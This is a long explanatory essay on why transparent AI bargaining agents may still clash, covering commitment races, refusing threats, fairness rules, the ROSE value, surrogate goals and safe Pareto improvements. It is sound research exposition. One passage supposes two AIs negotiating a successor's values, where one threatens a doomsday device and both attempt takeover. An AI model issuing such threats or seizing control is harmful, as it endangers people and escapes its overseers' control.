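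Programs can also fail to coordinate when one of them is able to give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. The first person gets 3 from meeting in slot 1 and 1 from meeting in slot 2, while the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Each gets 1 from meeting in slot 3 and 0 if they don't meet.

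One sensible program insists on its principal's favourite slot unless the other program is rigid, in which case it gives way. The best reply to that program is a rigid one, which gets 3. Suppose each person thinks the other will submit either the sensible program or a rigid one. Giving way from the start would bring 1 for certain, so a rigid program is better if the chance of facing the sensible one is above one in three. If both people think the chance is that high, both submit rigid programs and they never meet. Each program is the best choice given its principal's beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium.

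### Why an agent might refuse to adapt

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni grants the optimists most of their assumptions. His two agents can make fully credible conditional commitments and have no private information of the kind Fearon studied. In the follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, he asks why they might still make incompatible demands. He considers three ways one agent, B, could try to make its demand compatible with A's, and argues that none is guaranteed to work.

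Suppose A registers its program on a server that both agents trust, and B reads it before choosing its own. B can then ask for exactly what A leaves. But A may be able to tell that B has looked, and an agent that looks probably intends to adapt. A therefore has a reason to submit a program that demands 8 units from an agent that has looked and less from one that hasn't. If the program can't detect whether B has looked, A could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as B visits.

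Looking would then bring B only 2 units. If B could instead lock in a demand for 5 without looking, it would get 5 if A's demand was compatible and −5 if they clashed and attacked each other. B therefore does better not to look if it thinks the chance of a clash is below 30 per cent. B could also look and insist on 5 anyway, but then looking wouldn't protect it from a clash. An agent may even shut off the channels that could reveal the other's commitments, to show that a high demand from the other wouldn't influence it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other agent might do the same.

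B could also choose its program without looking and let the program adapt. For example, the program might start by demanding 5 but accept as little as 2 if that was the only way to avoid a clash. But A's program can read B's and check whether it will accept less. In the table below, A's program either reads B's program and makes the highest demand that B will accept, or demands 6 whatever it reads. A's payoff comes first.

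| | A reads and adapts | A always demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **B always demands 5** | 5, 5 | −5, −5 |
| **B starts at 5 but accepts as little as 2** | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |

By being flexible rather than rigid, B gets 3 units less if A adapts but 9 units more if A is rigid. B therefore expects to do better with the rigid program if it thinks the chance that A is rigid is below 25 per cent. A has a similar reason to be rigid, and if both are, they attack each other. Both agents know how bad that outcome would be, but each accepts what it believes is a small risk of it to avoid a poor deal.

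Flexibility carries this penalty when a greedy partner can exploit it. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving either agent worse off, are meant to avoid the penalty.

### Sharing a decision theory

The remaining possibility is that A and B choose compatible demands because they think alike, without either adapting to the other. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what its choice reveals about the world, including what a similar agent is likely to do. Suppose B faces an exact copy of itself in the same position. If B demands 6, its copy will too and they will clash, but if B demands 5 they will split the units evenly, so evidential reasoning favours 5. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that such encounters would be extremely rare for people but normal for software,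 because many users may run copies of the same agent.

This can work even if the agents aren't exact copies. Suppose B thinks there is a probability p that A's demand will match its own, and that A will otherwise ask for only 4. Demanding 5 gets B 5 units either way. Demanding 6 gets it an average of 6(1 − p) − 5p = 6 − 11p, which is less than 5 if p is above 9 per cent. If A would otherwise settle for 1, p would have to be above 29 per cent to deter B from demanding 9. A modest link between the agents' decisions can therefore be enough to deter B from demanding more than 5, provided B believes the link exists.

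In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that sharing a decision theory is not enough to link two agents' choices. They can still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about other agents, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. For instance, A may see two equal parties and demand 5, while B sees a joint venture to which it contributed more and demands 6. B's demand is then poor evidence about A's, so the theory gives B little reason to lower its own demand.

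Capable agents also may not converge on a single best way of bargaining, because how well a method works depends on the other agents it encounters. An agent that has mostly dealt with others that give way will learn to demand a lot, while one that has dealt with others that retaliate will learn to be cautious. An agent that expects the other to give way also has a reason to make its own decision harder to predict from the other's, which weakens any link between their decisions.

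DiGiovanni also doubts that competition would favour evidential reasoning over causal reasoning. A purely causal reasoner can still submit the copy-checking program in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because submitting it causes the other program to cooperate. More generally, it can commit in advance to policies that others will reward. Both kinds of reasoner may therefore survive.

Some decision theorists recommend being updateless, which means following the policy that would have looked best before one learned anything about the situation. This could prevent some foolish commitments. An updateless agent that locked in one bargaining rule only because it hadn't thought of another could recognise this and act as a wiser version of itself would have wished. But an updateless agent also refuses to let the other's demand influence its own if that would weaken its position. DiGiovanni points out that two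 such agents again face a game of Chicken.

Identical reasoning helps agents most when their positions are also identical. Even exact copies can fail if one of them has to give way, as in Bach or Stravinsky, where the language models often failed.

### Must rational agents reach equilibrium?

These arguments assume that A and B can be wrong about each other's plans. One reply is that rational agents can avoid such mistakes by introspection. A can ask what it would do in B's position, and if B is equally rational, its answer should match B's plan. David Pearce objected in 1984, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, that this "takes for granted that there is a unique rational choice".

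In the demand game, both agents can demand 6 and clash even if each knows that the other is rational. A expects B to demand 4 because it thinks B expects A to demand 6, and this chain of beliefs can go on forever without an error in reasoning. B can hold the same beliefs with the roles reversed.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in 1996 that there is no special kind of rationality for dealing with other agents. To someone making a decision, what others do is, like the weather, "just facts about an uncertain world". Rationality governs how an agent acts on its beliefs but doesn't supply beliefs about what others will choose. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey had made a similar point about Bayesian rationality. It requires agents to hold consistent probabilities and revise them in the light of evidence, but they observed that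 none of its standards specifies how players should form probabilities about each other's choices.

Introspection should still work between agents that are similar enough. DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that only members of the same cluster can predict each other well by introspection. People provide a rough parallel. Torges cites a 2005 study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from university students in Western countries usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. These groups presumably differed more in what they had learned to expect than in their ability to reason.

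Another reply is that agents will learn what to expect from each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) makes this idea precise. Its players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, and choose the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, they will eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the two-player version, each player's beliefs must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that the player gives positive probability to the strategy the other has chosen.

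*Fixed points in mortal population games* describes this condition as very strict and notes that learning fails when players don't meet it. Suppose A believes that B will always demand 4, always demand 5 or always demand 6, but B actually raises its demand whenever A lowers its own. A gave this strategy no probability, and Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero, so A could keep revising its beliefs without ever considering the right explanation. The condition is harder to meet when programs respond to other programs, because a demand could depend in so many ways on what the program reads.

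The theorem also concerns where the players end up, so it allows any number of clashes along the way. A and B might lose 20 units in each clash, and if a clash is a war, they may not get another round. The theorem also does not guarantee that they reach a good equilibrium. In experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in both repeated games and program games, where cooperation would also have been stable.

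Agents could study each other's records instead of learning from repeated clashes, but DiGiovanni argues that this evidence would leave several forecasts reasonable. If A studies how B has bargained with others, it sees decisions based on what B then believed about its opponents, and B's beliefs have changed since. The stakes may also have been lower, or a court may have been available. A also has the incentive he described earlier, to commit before it learns too much. Each agent may therefore prefer not to acquire the knowledge that would bring them to an equilibrium.

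### A proposed solution and its author's doubts

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that agents don't have to rush to commit. An agent that wants to avoid being influenced can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it learns what the other has committed to. The author expected very intelligent agents to use this time to settle on nearly compatible demands, and suggested a rule to limit the harm from small errors.

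Suppose each agent demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. This extra penalty is meant to leave an agent worse off for making a greedy demand. Each round of destruction triggers a smaller one, until both agents are left with 47 per cent.

If two agents divide 10 units under this rule and each demands 5.1, each gets 4.7 and they lose only 0.6 in total. But if each demands 6, each gets 2 and they lose 6, and if each demands two-thirds of the units, they get nothing. The rule helps agents that already almost agree about what is fair, but agents that confidently expect different deals would still lose most of what they had to divide.

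On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. The solution required agents not to accidentally imagine each other so accurately that they learned each other's commitments too soon. Three days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose an agent refuses to yield to extreme demands, except from agents that committed before they could have known about this exception. Yielding to those agents avoids a clash and seems to encourage nobody, since they couldn't have counted on the exception. But if agents make this exception, those that commit early and in ignorance still win, so the race may resume.

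A commenter argued that agents would learn to distrust anyone who arrived with an extreme commitment, and that their refusals would make such commitments unprofitable. The author thought this might be right, but had become less certain that the races would end fairly. The author still thought the rule might have a more limited use in stopping a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

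### How likely is failure?

The arguments against the optimistic case show that capable, transparent agents could fail to agree, but not that they usually would. The claim that miscoordination is "inevitable or rational" seems false to DiGiovanni, who in 2023 expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. One of his reasons is that a greedy demand is usually riskier than a fair one because fewer agents will accept it.

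The example with rigid and flexible programs also gives some grounds for optimism. B does better by being rigid only while it thinks A is unlikely to be rigid, so agents with accurate beliefs would have a reason to become more flexible as rigid opponents became more common. But if a quarter of the agents on each side were rigid and made incompatible demands, one encounter in 16 would still end in mutual attack. With less accurate beliefs, the rate could be much higher or lower, and none of these theories predicts those beliefs.

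Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis. Advanced agents may be reasonable enough to work out an acceptable bargaining rule together, as Stastny and colleagues suggested training them to do, but developers might not train agents in a way that rewards this. Each possible rule also favours one side, so choosing a rule is another bargaining problem.

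Agents may also face important negotiations long before they are superintelligent. DiGiovanni points out that skill at problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't imply skill at bargaining, and that the people who build early systems could lock in bad commitments themselves. For example, a developer might train its agent to insist on an even split, thinking this was safe, but make no provision for meeting an agent that disagreed.

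## Can a bargaining rule take the profit out of threats?

The simplest such rule is never to give in to a threat. Take the earlier case in which A and B hold 5 units each and A binds itself to attack unless B hands over 3. A ends with 8 if B gives in, 4 if B refuses, and 5 if it makes no threat. If p is the probability that B gives in, the threat leaves A with an average of 8p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 5 only when p is above 1/4. So if A is more than 75 per cent sure that B will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat.

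The policy can benefit B too. If B always gives in, it ends with 2 whenever A threatens it. If B always refuses, it keeps 5 when the policy deters A and gets 1 when it doesn't, so refusing is better if it deters more than a quarter of the threats. A worse attack raises this threshold, which would be 92.5 per cent if the attack did 40 units of damage instead of 4.

A reputation for refusing can also deter later threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests this may be why many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in. But a policy of refusing protects an agent only if others can tell that the agent has it. If A can't tell its targets apart and more than a quarter of them give in, A does best to threaten them all, including the ones that refuse.

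If A has already committed, B loses 1 unit by refusing and gains nothing in this encounter. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argues that B should follow the same policy anyway, because agents that yield to early commitments encourage others to make them. In replies to readers, Samin allows an exception for obstacles that weren't created to influence B. For example, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that happens to roll into the road, but not one that somebody put there to make drivers swerve. B therefore has to know why A is committed, and A has a reason to disguise a commitment it made to influence B.

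One reader replied that A has as much reason to ignore B's policy as B has to ignore A's commitments. If each ignores the other, A attacks. Targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but the reader thought other differences could favour the threatener.

The agents may also define threats differently. Samin counts something as a threat only if the agent would do it purely to influence the other side. A bank's warning that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't a threat by this definition, because repossession is in the bank's interest anyway. A's attack is a threat, because A loses a unit by attacking and gains nothing directly.

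But by this test any firm demand could be a threat. If A insists on 6 of the 10 units and walks away from an even split, it gives up 5 units to press its demand. If B insists on 5 and walks away from A's offer of 4, it gives up 4 units for the same reason. Each can accuse the other of making threats and refuse to give in. In Chicken, a driver who never yields to threats can ignore the other's plan to go straight, and two drivers who both do this will crash.

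### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a less rigid rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He wanted agents with slightly different ideas of fairness to be able to make deals without rewarding anyone for exaggerating. Under his rule, B may accept less than what it considers its fair share, but only if A also ends up with less than B considers fair. For example, if B thinks 5 each is fair, it might accept a deal that gives A 4.9 and B 4.5 and throws the rest away.

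A later version, in Yudkowsky's online story *planecrash*, relies on random refusal instead of waste. Suppose A names its share of the 10 units and B can only accept or refuse. If A demands x, where x is above 5, B accepts with probability just under 5/x. When A demands 6, B accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so A averages slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5. If A demands 5.5 because it thinks that is fair, B still accepts about 91 per cent of the time.

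The table shows the highest rate at which B can accept each demand without making the demand profitable. The last column shows how often people accepted the same split of $10 in an experiment cited in *Ultimatum Game*.

| A demands | Limit on B's acceptance rate | B's average | Average units burned | People who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0 | 96% |
| 5.5 | 90.9% | 4.09 | 0.91 | – |
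| 6 | 83.3% | 3.33 | 1.67 | 79% |
| 7 | 71.4% | 2.14 | 2.86 | 45% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 0.56 | 4.44 | 20% |

If A always demanded 5.5 and B always refused anything less than 5, they would never make a deal and lose all 10 units each time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they lose an average of 0.91. Two agents this rigid would fail to agree even if one thought 5 was fair and the other 5.01. But if B accepted every offer, A would have no reason to offer it a fair share.

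The rule works only if B sometimes refuses, and others believe that it will, even though B loses 4 units by refusing a demand for 6. A single acceptance is little evidence of whether B follows the rule, but a public record of its past decisions might be enough to show it.

Some waste may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient while giving agents no incentive to lie about their utilities, and Yudkowsky proposed his rule in response. Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version, in which each agent gets what the other thinks is its fair share. If A thinks a fair split is 5.5 for itself and 4.5 for B, and B thinks it is 5 each, then A gets 5, B gets 4.5, and only half a unit is wasted. But A gets 5 whatever it claims to believe, so it could claim that 9 for itself and 1 for B was fair, and leave B with 1 without losing anything. Yudkowsky's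 rule gives A a reason not to do this, because A's average payoff falls slightly below 5 if it asks for more.

People refuse greedy demands far more often than the rule requires. Demanding $7 from the people in the experiment would earn an average of $3.15, compared with $4.80 for demanding $5. Refusing this often may be sensible when some people are easy to exploit. Suppose B accepts a demand for 7 with probability 0.7, so that A averages 4.9 against B. If more than one agent in 14 would accept the same demand with probability 0.9, and A can't tell which agents these are, A does better by demanding 7 from everyone. B therefore has to consider the other agents A might be facing when it sets its acceptance rate.

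Samin applies the rule to threats as well. A gains from threatening to attack unless B hands over 3 units only if B gives in more than a quarter of the time, so B can give in just under a quarter of the time without encouraging the threat. B then averages about 1.25 when A threatens it, compared with 1 if it never gave in. The rule helps the target much more when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver gains 5 if the other swerves, loses 100 in a crash, and could fairly expect 2. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the first with less than 2 on average. These calculations require knowing the threatener's payoffs, and Samin advises a target that knows nothing about them never to give in.

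The rule is harder to apply when A can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose A first demands 9, which B accepts about 56 per cent of the time, and offers an even split if B refuses. A would average about 7.2 and B 2.8. Samin proposes rejecting every opening offer, explaining the rule, and applying it only to the other side's final offer. But A may have an honest reason to improve an offer it had called final, such as losing another buyer. One reader pointed out that B often can't tell whether the reason is honest, and would lose good deals by refusing to reopen talks.

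DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a policy of this kind solves bargaining only if nearly all agents adopt it or choose their own demands in response to it. He accepts that the 2013 procedure gives neither agent a reason to exaggerate once both have agreed to use it, but A may not agree. As in the commitment race, if A is 95 per cent sure that B will yield, it expects 5.45 from a flat demand for 6, which is more than it could get from a B that follows the rule.

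Agreeing to the procedure also makes disagreement less harmful, so A may worry that B will demand more than it otherwise would. B could promise not to, but the promise would be hard to verify because it depends on what B would have demanded if A had opted out.

The rule also has no formal derivation from a theory of rational choice, as *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges. It takes as given what each agent considers fair and limits the loss from small differences between those views. If A sincerely thought that 9 was its fair share, the two agents would still fail to make a deal 44 per cent of the time.

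### The ROSE value

Another approach is to change the standard of fairness so that agents gain nothing from being able to harm each other. The CoCo value, by contrast, rewards agents for finding new ways to hurt each other. It splits the highest possible total equally, then adjusts for who would come out ahead in open competition. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor gives the example of an action that one player doesn't care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Just having this option entitles the first player to $500.

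Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, traces the problem to the axiom that an extra option never lowers a player's value. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gains a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably expect the driver to swerve some of the time too, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

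Diffractor first suggested splitting the gains over a fallback in which each agent does what is best for itself given what the other does. In the running example, neither agent attacks in that fallback, so they split the 10 units evenly. But many games have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor had no good way to choose between them. One commenter defended the reasoning behind the CoCo value, arguing that if an agent can choose its policy in advance, planning to go straight if talks fail may be rational when it would get the agent a better deal.

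In September 2022 Diffractor proposed a more developed solution called the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For two agents that can pay each other, it works like this:

1. A moves first and chooses an action, expecting B to respond with whatever is best for B.
2. A pays B just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. Let sA be the most that A can keep this way.
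3. B then proposes the plan with the highest total of all, T. A gets sA, and B keeps T − sA.
4. The same steps with B moving first give B sB and leave A with T − sB. Each agent's ROSE value is its average over the two orders.

A therefore gets (T + sA − sB)/2. This looks like the formula for A's share in Nash's threat model, but it replaces the payoffs from mutual threats with what each agent could get from a partner that simply looks after itself.

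Suppose again that A and B hold 5 units each and only A can attack. If A moves first and holds back, the highest total is 10 and B can get 5 by itself, which leaves 5 for A. If A attacks, the total falls to 5 and B is left with 1, so A can keep only 4. Attacking leaves A worse off, so sA is 5. If B moves first, it can also keep 5, because A does best by holding back. Each agent's ROSE value is therefore 5.

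A gains nothing from a more destructive attack, because it lowers the total and B's own best payoff by the same amount, and A can keep only the difference between them. Diffractor proves more generally that everyone's ROSE value stays the same when agents gain the power to destroy any amount of one another's utility without losing any of their own.

| What A can do | A's CoCo value | A's ROSE value |
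|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Attack for 4 units of damage | 6.5 | 5 |
| Attack for 100 units of damage | 54.5 | 5 |
| Attack for 4 units of damage, but only if B refuses to hand over 3 units | 6.5 | 6.5 |

### Bread and conditional threats

One reader objected with an example in which Bob, a baker, has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. If the loaf is worth $5 to her, the CoCo value gives each of them $2.50. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob one cent, which is enough to persuade him because he gains nothing by throwing the loaf away. The CoCo value rewards both the power to withhold help and the power to do harm, while the ROSE value rewards neither.

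The reader also offered a partial answer. Bob could phone Alice before baking, when the ingredients would still cost him $1, and she would agree to pay $1.01. If there was only an even chance that she would want bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. On average, Bob then covers his costs but still makes only a cent of profit.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. The theorem covers attacks that do the same damage whatever B does. Suppose instead that A can set its attack to happen only if B refuses to hand over 3 units. If A moves first, B gets 2 by complying or 1 by refusing. The highest total is still 10, so A can now keep 8. The outcome when B moves first is unchanged, so A's ROSE value rises to 6.5. If A demanded just under 4 units, the most B would hand over to avoid the attack, A's value would be almost 7. That is more than its CoCo value, because A never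 has to take the loss that attacking would cause it.

Diffractor acknowledged this weakness but replied that the profit from a conditional threat depends on how much the threatener can take, not on how much it can destroy. If A could threaten 100 units of damage, it could demand everything B has, but its ROSE value would be only 7.5, compared with a CoCo value of 54.5. If both agents can make equally strong conditional threats, they return to an even split. Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem, though much of the work on it was unfinished.

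A good rule may need to respect some conditional threats. A reader gave the example of fighting off a thief who breaks into his house to take his gold. His defence makes stealing worse for the thief without changing the payoffs of the thief's other actions, so it has the same structure as A's conditional attack. Yet most people would want a bargaining rule to respect his defence. Telling the two apart requires a prior view of who owns the gold, which the payoffs alone don't provide.

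### Choosing between ROSE points

When agents can't pay each other, the method needs an exchange rate between their utilities, which it takes from the trade-off between them at the proposed deal. For two agents, the test is whether each would give up the same amount, at that rate, compared with the best outcome it could hope for. Because the rate can differ from deal to deal, more than one deal can pass, so there may be several ROSE points.

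The two assets X and Y show how large the problem can be. The efficient deals run from (0, 10) through (8, 6) to (10, 0), and three of them pass the test: (5, 7.5), (8, 6) and (8.33, 5). A would naturally choose the last, which gives it 8.33, and B the first, which gives it 7.5. If each insisted on its favourite, the deal would fail. Their demands would be further apart than when A followed the Nash solution and B followed Kalai–Smorodinsky.

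Diffractor suggested treating the choice of ROSE point as a new bargaining problem and applying the rule again. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin and letting the winner take its favourite deal, so the range of possible outcomes should shrink with each round. Diffractor hadn't proved that the range always shrinks.

It does shrink in the two-asset case if failing to choose leaves each agent with its worst ROSE outcome, which is 5 for both. The second round then has a single ROSE point, at (6.67, 6.67). But if failure in the second round still leaves both agents with 0, the same three points pass the test again and the agents are no closer to a deal. A reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from threatening everyone's whole payoff to get its preferred point. Diffractor replied that nothing can prevent such behaviour, but that players can keep the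 stubborn player from gaining by it if they use Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure, which starts from each player's own idea of a fair outcome.

Agents could combine the two approaches from the start, but they would still need similar ideas of what counts as fair or as a threat. Suppose A and B have yet to divide the 10 units, and only A can attack. A follows the CoCo value, demands 6.5 and will attack if B refuses. B follows the ROSE value, regards 5 as fair and sees the rest of A's demand as extortion. To keep A's average payoff below 5, B can accept just under 80 per cent of the time. So even though each agent follows a defensible rule, they would fail to reach a deal, and A would attack, about one time in five.

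## Can agents make failure cheaper without agreeing on what is fair?

Another approach keeps the agents' demands the same but changes what happens when they clash. A and B agree in advance that a clash won't end in a real attack. This makes both better off if their demands clash and changes nothing otherwise, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness. A change that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were, is called a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

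According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" a year later in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. The formal theory began with Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

### Instructing a delegate

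In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each is better off with an army, whatever the other does. Each must still choose whether to demand the desert or give it up, which is hard because each wants the other to give it up. Each country's parliament leaves this choice to a commission of experts. It trusts the commission's judgement but can't predict its decision.

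The parliaments can improve on this without predicting anything. They forbid their commissions to use armies, and if both commissions make unarmed demands, the parliaments pay them as if there had been a war.

| Who demands the desert | Original result for the countries | What the new instructions reward | New result for the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
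| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same rewards as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case the result is unchanged.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a new set of instructions an SPI if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the original ones. The certainty rests on two assumptions about the delegates:

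- **Bad options don't matter.** Delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their other choices.
- **Structure is all that matters.** Delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

The first assumption can fail if the delegates can make commitments of their own. The second can fail if names create focal points, as "heads" did in Schelling's experiment. The instructions must also depend on each other, since Bobbesia could invade if Aliceland alone gave up its army. Programs that read each other's code can create this dependence. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can make any SPI an equilibrium, as long as the original instructions give each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

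Sometimes one principal can create an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource and must each choose between two projects. Robot 1 gains by stealing the resource whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 restricts access, which slows both of them down. If Robot 1's owner credibly forbids it to steal, Robot 2's best choice is to allow free access. The owner also adjusts Robot 1's rewards so that choosing a project is the same problem as before. Both owners now do better, whichever projects the robots would have chosen.

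Finding an SPI can be difficult. Under the two assumptions alone, the principals must look among the options their delegates would otherwise ignore for a copy of the game the delegates would actually play, in which every outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a copy exists is NP-complete even for two players, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem is easy if few options survive the first assumption, or if the principals can tell their delegates to play as usual but replace any bad result with a better one. In the latter case, an SPI exists whenever the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome.

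Oesterheld has himself pointed out a gap in this theory. An SPI is better than the original instructions, but Aliceland might prefer some third instruction to both, such as always demanding the desert. Showing that a change would benefit everyone therefore does not show that each agent would choose it.

### Surrogate goals

A principal can also protect itself by changing what its agent cares about. Suppose A's principal makes A treat the deletion of a worthless digital file as being as bad as losing 4 units. B can then threaten to delete the file instead of attacking. If A is just as likely to give in, and B would lose slightly less by deleting the file than the 1 unit it would lose by attacking, B does better by threatening the file. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, B still loses about 1 unit, but A's principal loses nothing it values.

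The table shows what the principals get if talks fail and each agent carries out its threat.

| Who has a surrogate goal | A's principal gets | B's principal gets | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −5 | 20 |
| Only A | −1 | −5 | 16 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | 12 |

Most of the remaining loss comes from the agents' failure to divide the 10 units, which surrogate goals don't prevent. Surrogate goals also can't deflect harm that B would do for its own benefit, such as seizing territory it wants.

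A commitment never to give in to threats would make B worse off, but a surrogate goal doesn't. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another advantage, that the principal doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is. But the other side has to believe the agent really has the new goal.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* calls the exact requirement concession equivalence: the agent must be as likely to concede to a threat against the surrogate goal as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. An agent can follow this policy without changing its preferences in general.

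A threatener that doubts its target holds the surrogate goal will need a stronger incentive to threaten that goal instead of a real one. Suppose A and B hold 5 units each, and B demands 3 of A's. A real threat would succeed half the time, and B would lose 1 unit by carrying it out when it failed, so B averages 6 units from making one. If B is only 90 per cent sure that A cares about the file, it expects a threat to delete the file to succeed 45 per cent of the time. B then does better by threatening the file only if it would lose less than about 0.64 units by deleting it.

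The discount strengthens B's position, because B loses less by carrying out the threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this effect using the Nash solution. In Nash's threat model, a real attack would move 1.5 units of a deal from A to B, and a threat to the file that B could carry out at a loss of 0.64 would move 1.68. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. A's principal could therefore set a discount too small to deflect the threat, or give away more than it needs to.

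The principal could instead make its agent less likely to give in to real threats, which would also encourage B to threaten the file instead. But if B is too careless to notice the surrogate goal, the agent will resist real threats more often than its principal wanted, and B may carry them out.

### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a broader definition of an SPI, which covers any change to the agents' programs and doesn't depend on how delegates interpret a game. Let p be the programs the agents would originally have submitted, f(p) the changed programs, and Uᵢ the payoff to agent i. The change f is an SPI if

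Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every possible p,

and at least one agent does strictly better for some p. Because this must hold for every set of original programs, no single default has a special status. That is also a way to close the gap Oesterheld pointed out, if each agent would choose to make the change to whatever program it was considering.

Their main example is renegotiation. A renegotiation program works like this:

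1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, act as the original program would.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If the result would be inefficient, propose something that is at least as good for both agents.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. If they don't, act as the original program would.

Agents can agree to replace a destructive conflict with a less destructive one. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a half share of those values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. After renegotiation they make the same demands, but if the demands are incompatible, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device. The agents could also simulate a war and honour the result, or hold a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning. DiGiovanni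 suggests single combat as a historical precedent, though with important differences.

Suppose A and B can each demand 4, 5 or 6 units, and incompatible demands normally lead to mutual attack. They agree on a fallback in which each instead gets what it would have got by accepting the other's demand. If both demand 6, each gets 4 instead of −5, so their combined loss is 2 units instead of 20.

### Cheaper failure can encourage higher demands

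If A and B offer each other this fallback unconditionally, neither has any reason to make a modest demand. The table shows A's payoff for each pair of demands.

| A's payoff | B demands 4 | B demands 5 | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fallback:** A demands 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **No fallback:** A demands 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| **No fallback:** A demands 6 | 6 | −5 | −5 |
| **Fallback:** A demands 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
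| **Fallback:** A demands 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Fallback:** A demands 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With the fallback, A never does worse by demanding 6 than by demanding 4 or 5, and sometimes does better. The same is true for B. If both demand 6, each gets 4, although without the fallback they might have settled on 5 each. If they could demand any amount, the same reasoning would lead both to demand all 10 and get nothing. Armstrong's less wasteful version of Yudkowsky's rule had the same weakness, because an agent could exaggerate its fair share without losing anything.

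An agent can protect itself by renegotiating only with others that haven't raised their demands in response to its willingness to renegotiate. Suppose A demands 5, and B would demand 5 from an agent that doesn't renegotiate but 6 from one that does. A would get 5 if it didn't renegotiate and only 4 if it did. A should therefore renegotiate only if B demands the same amount as it would from an agent that doesn't. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. It removes B's reason to demand more, because A would then refuse to renegotiate.

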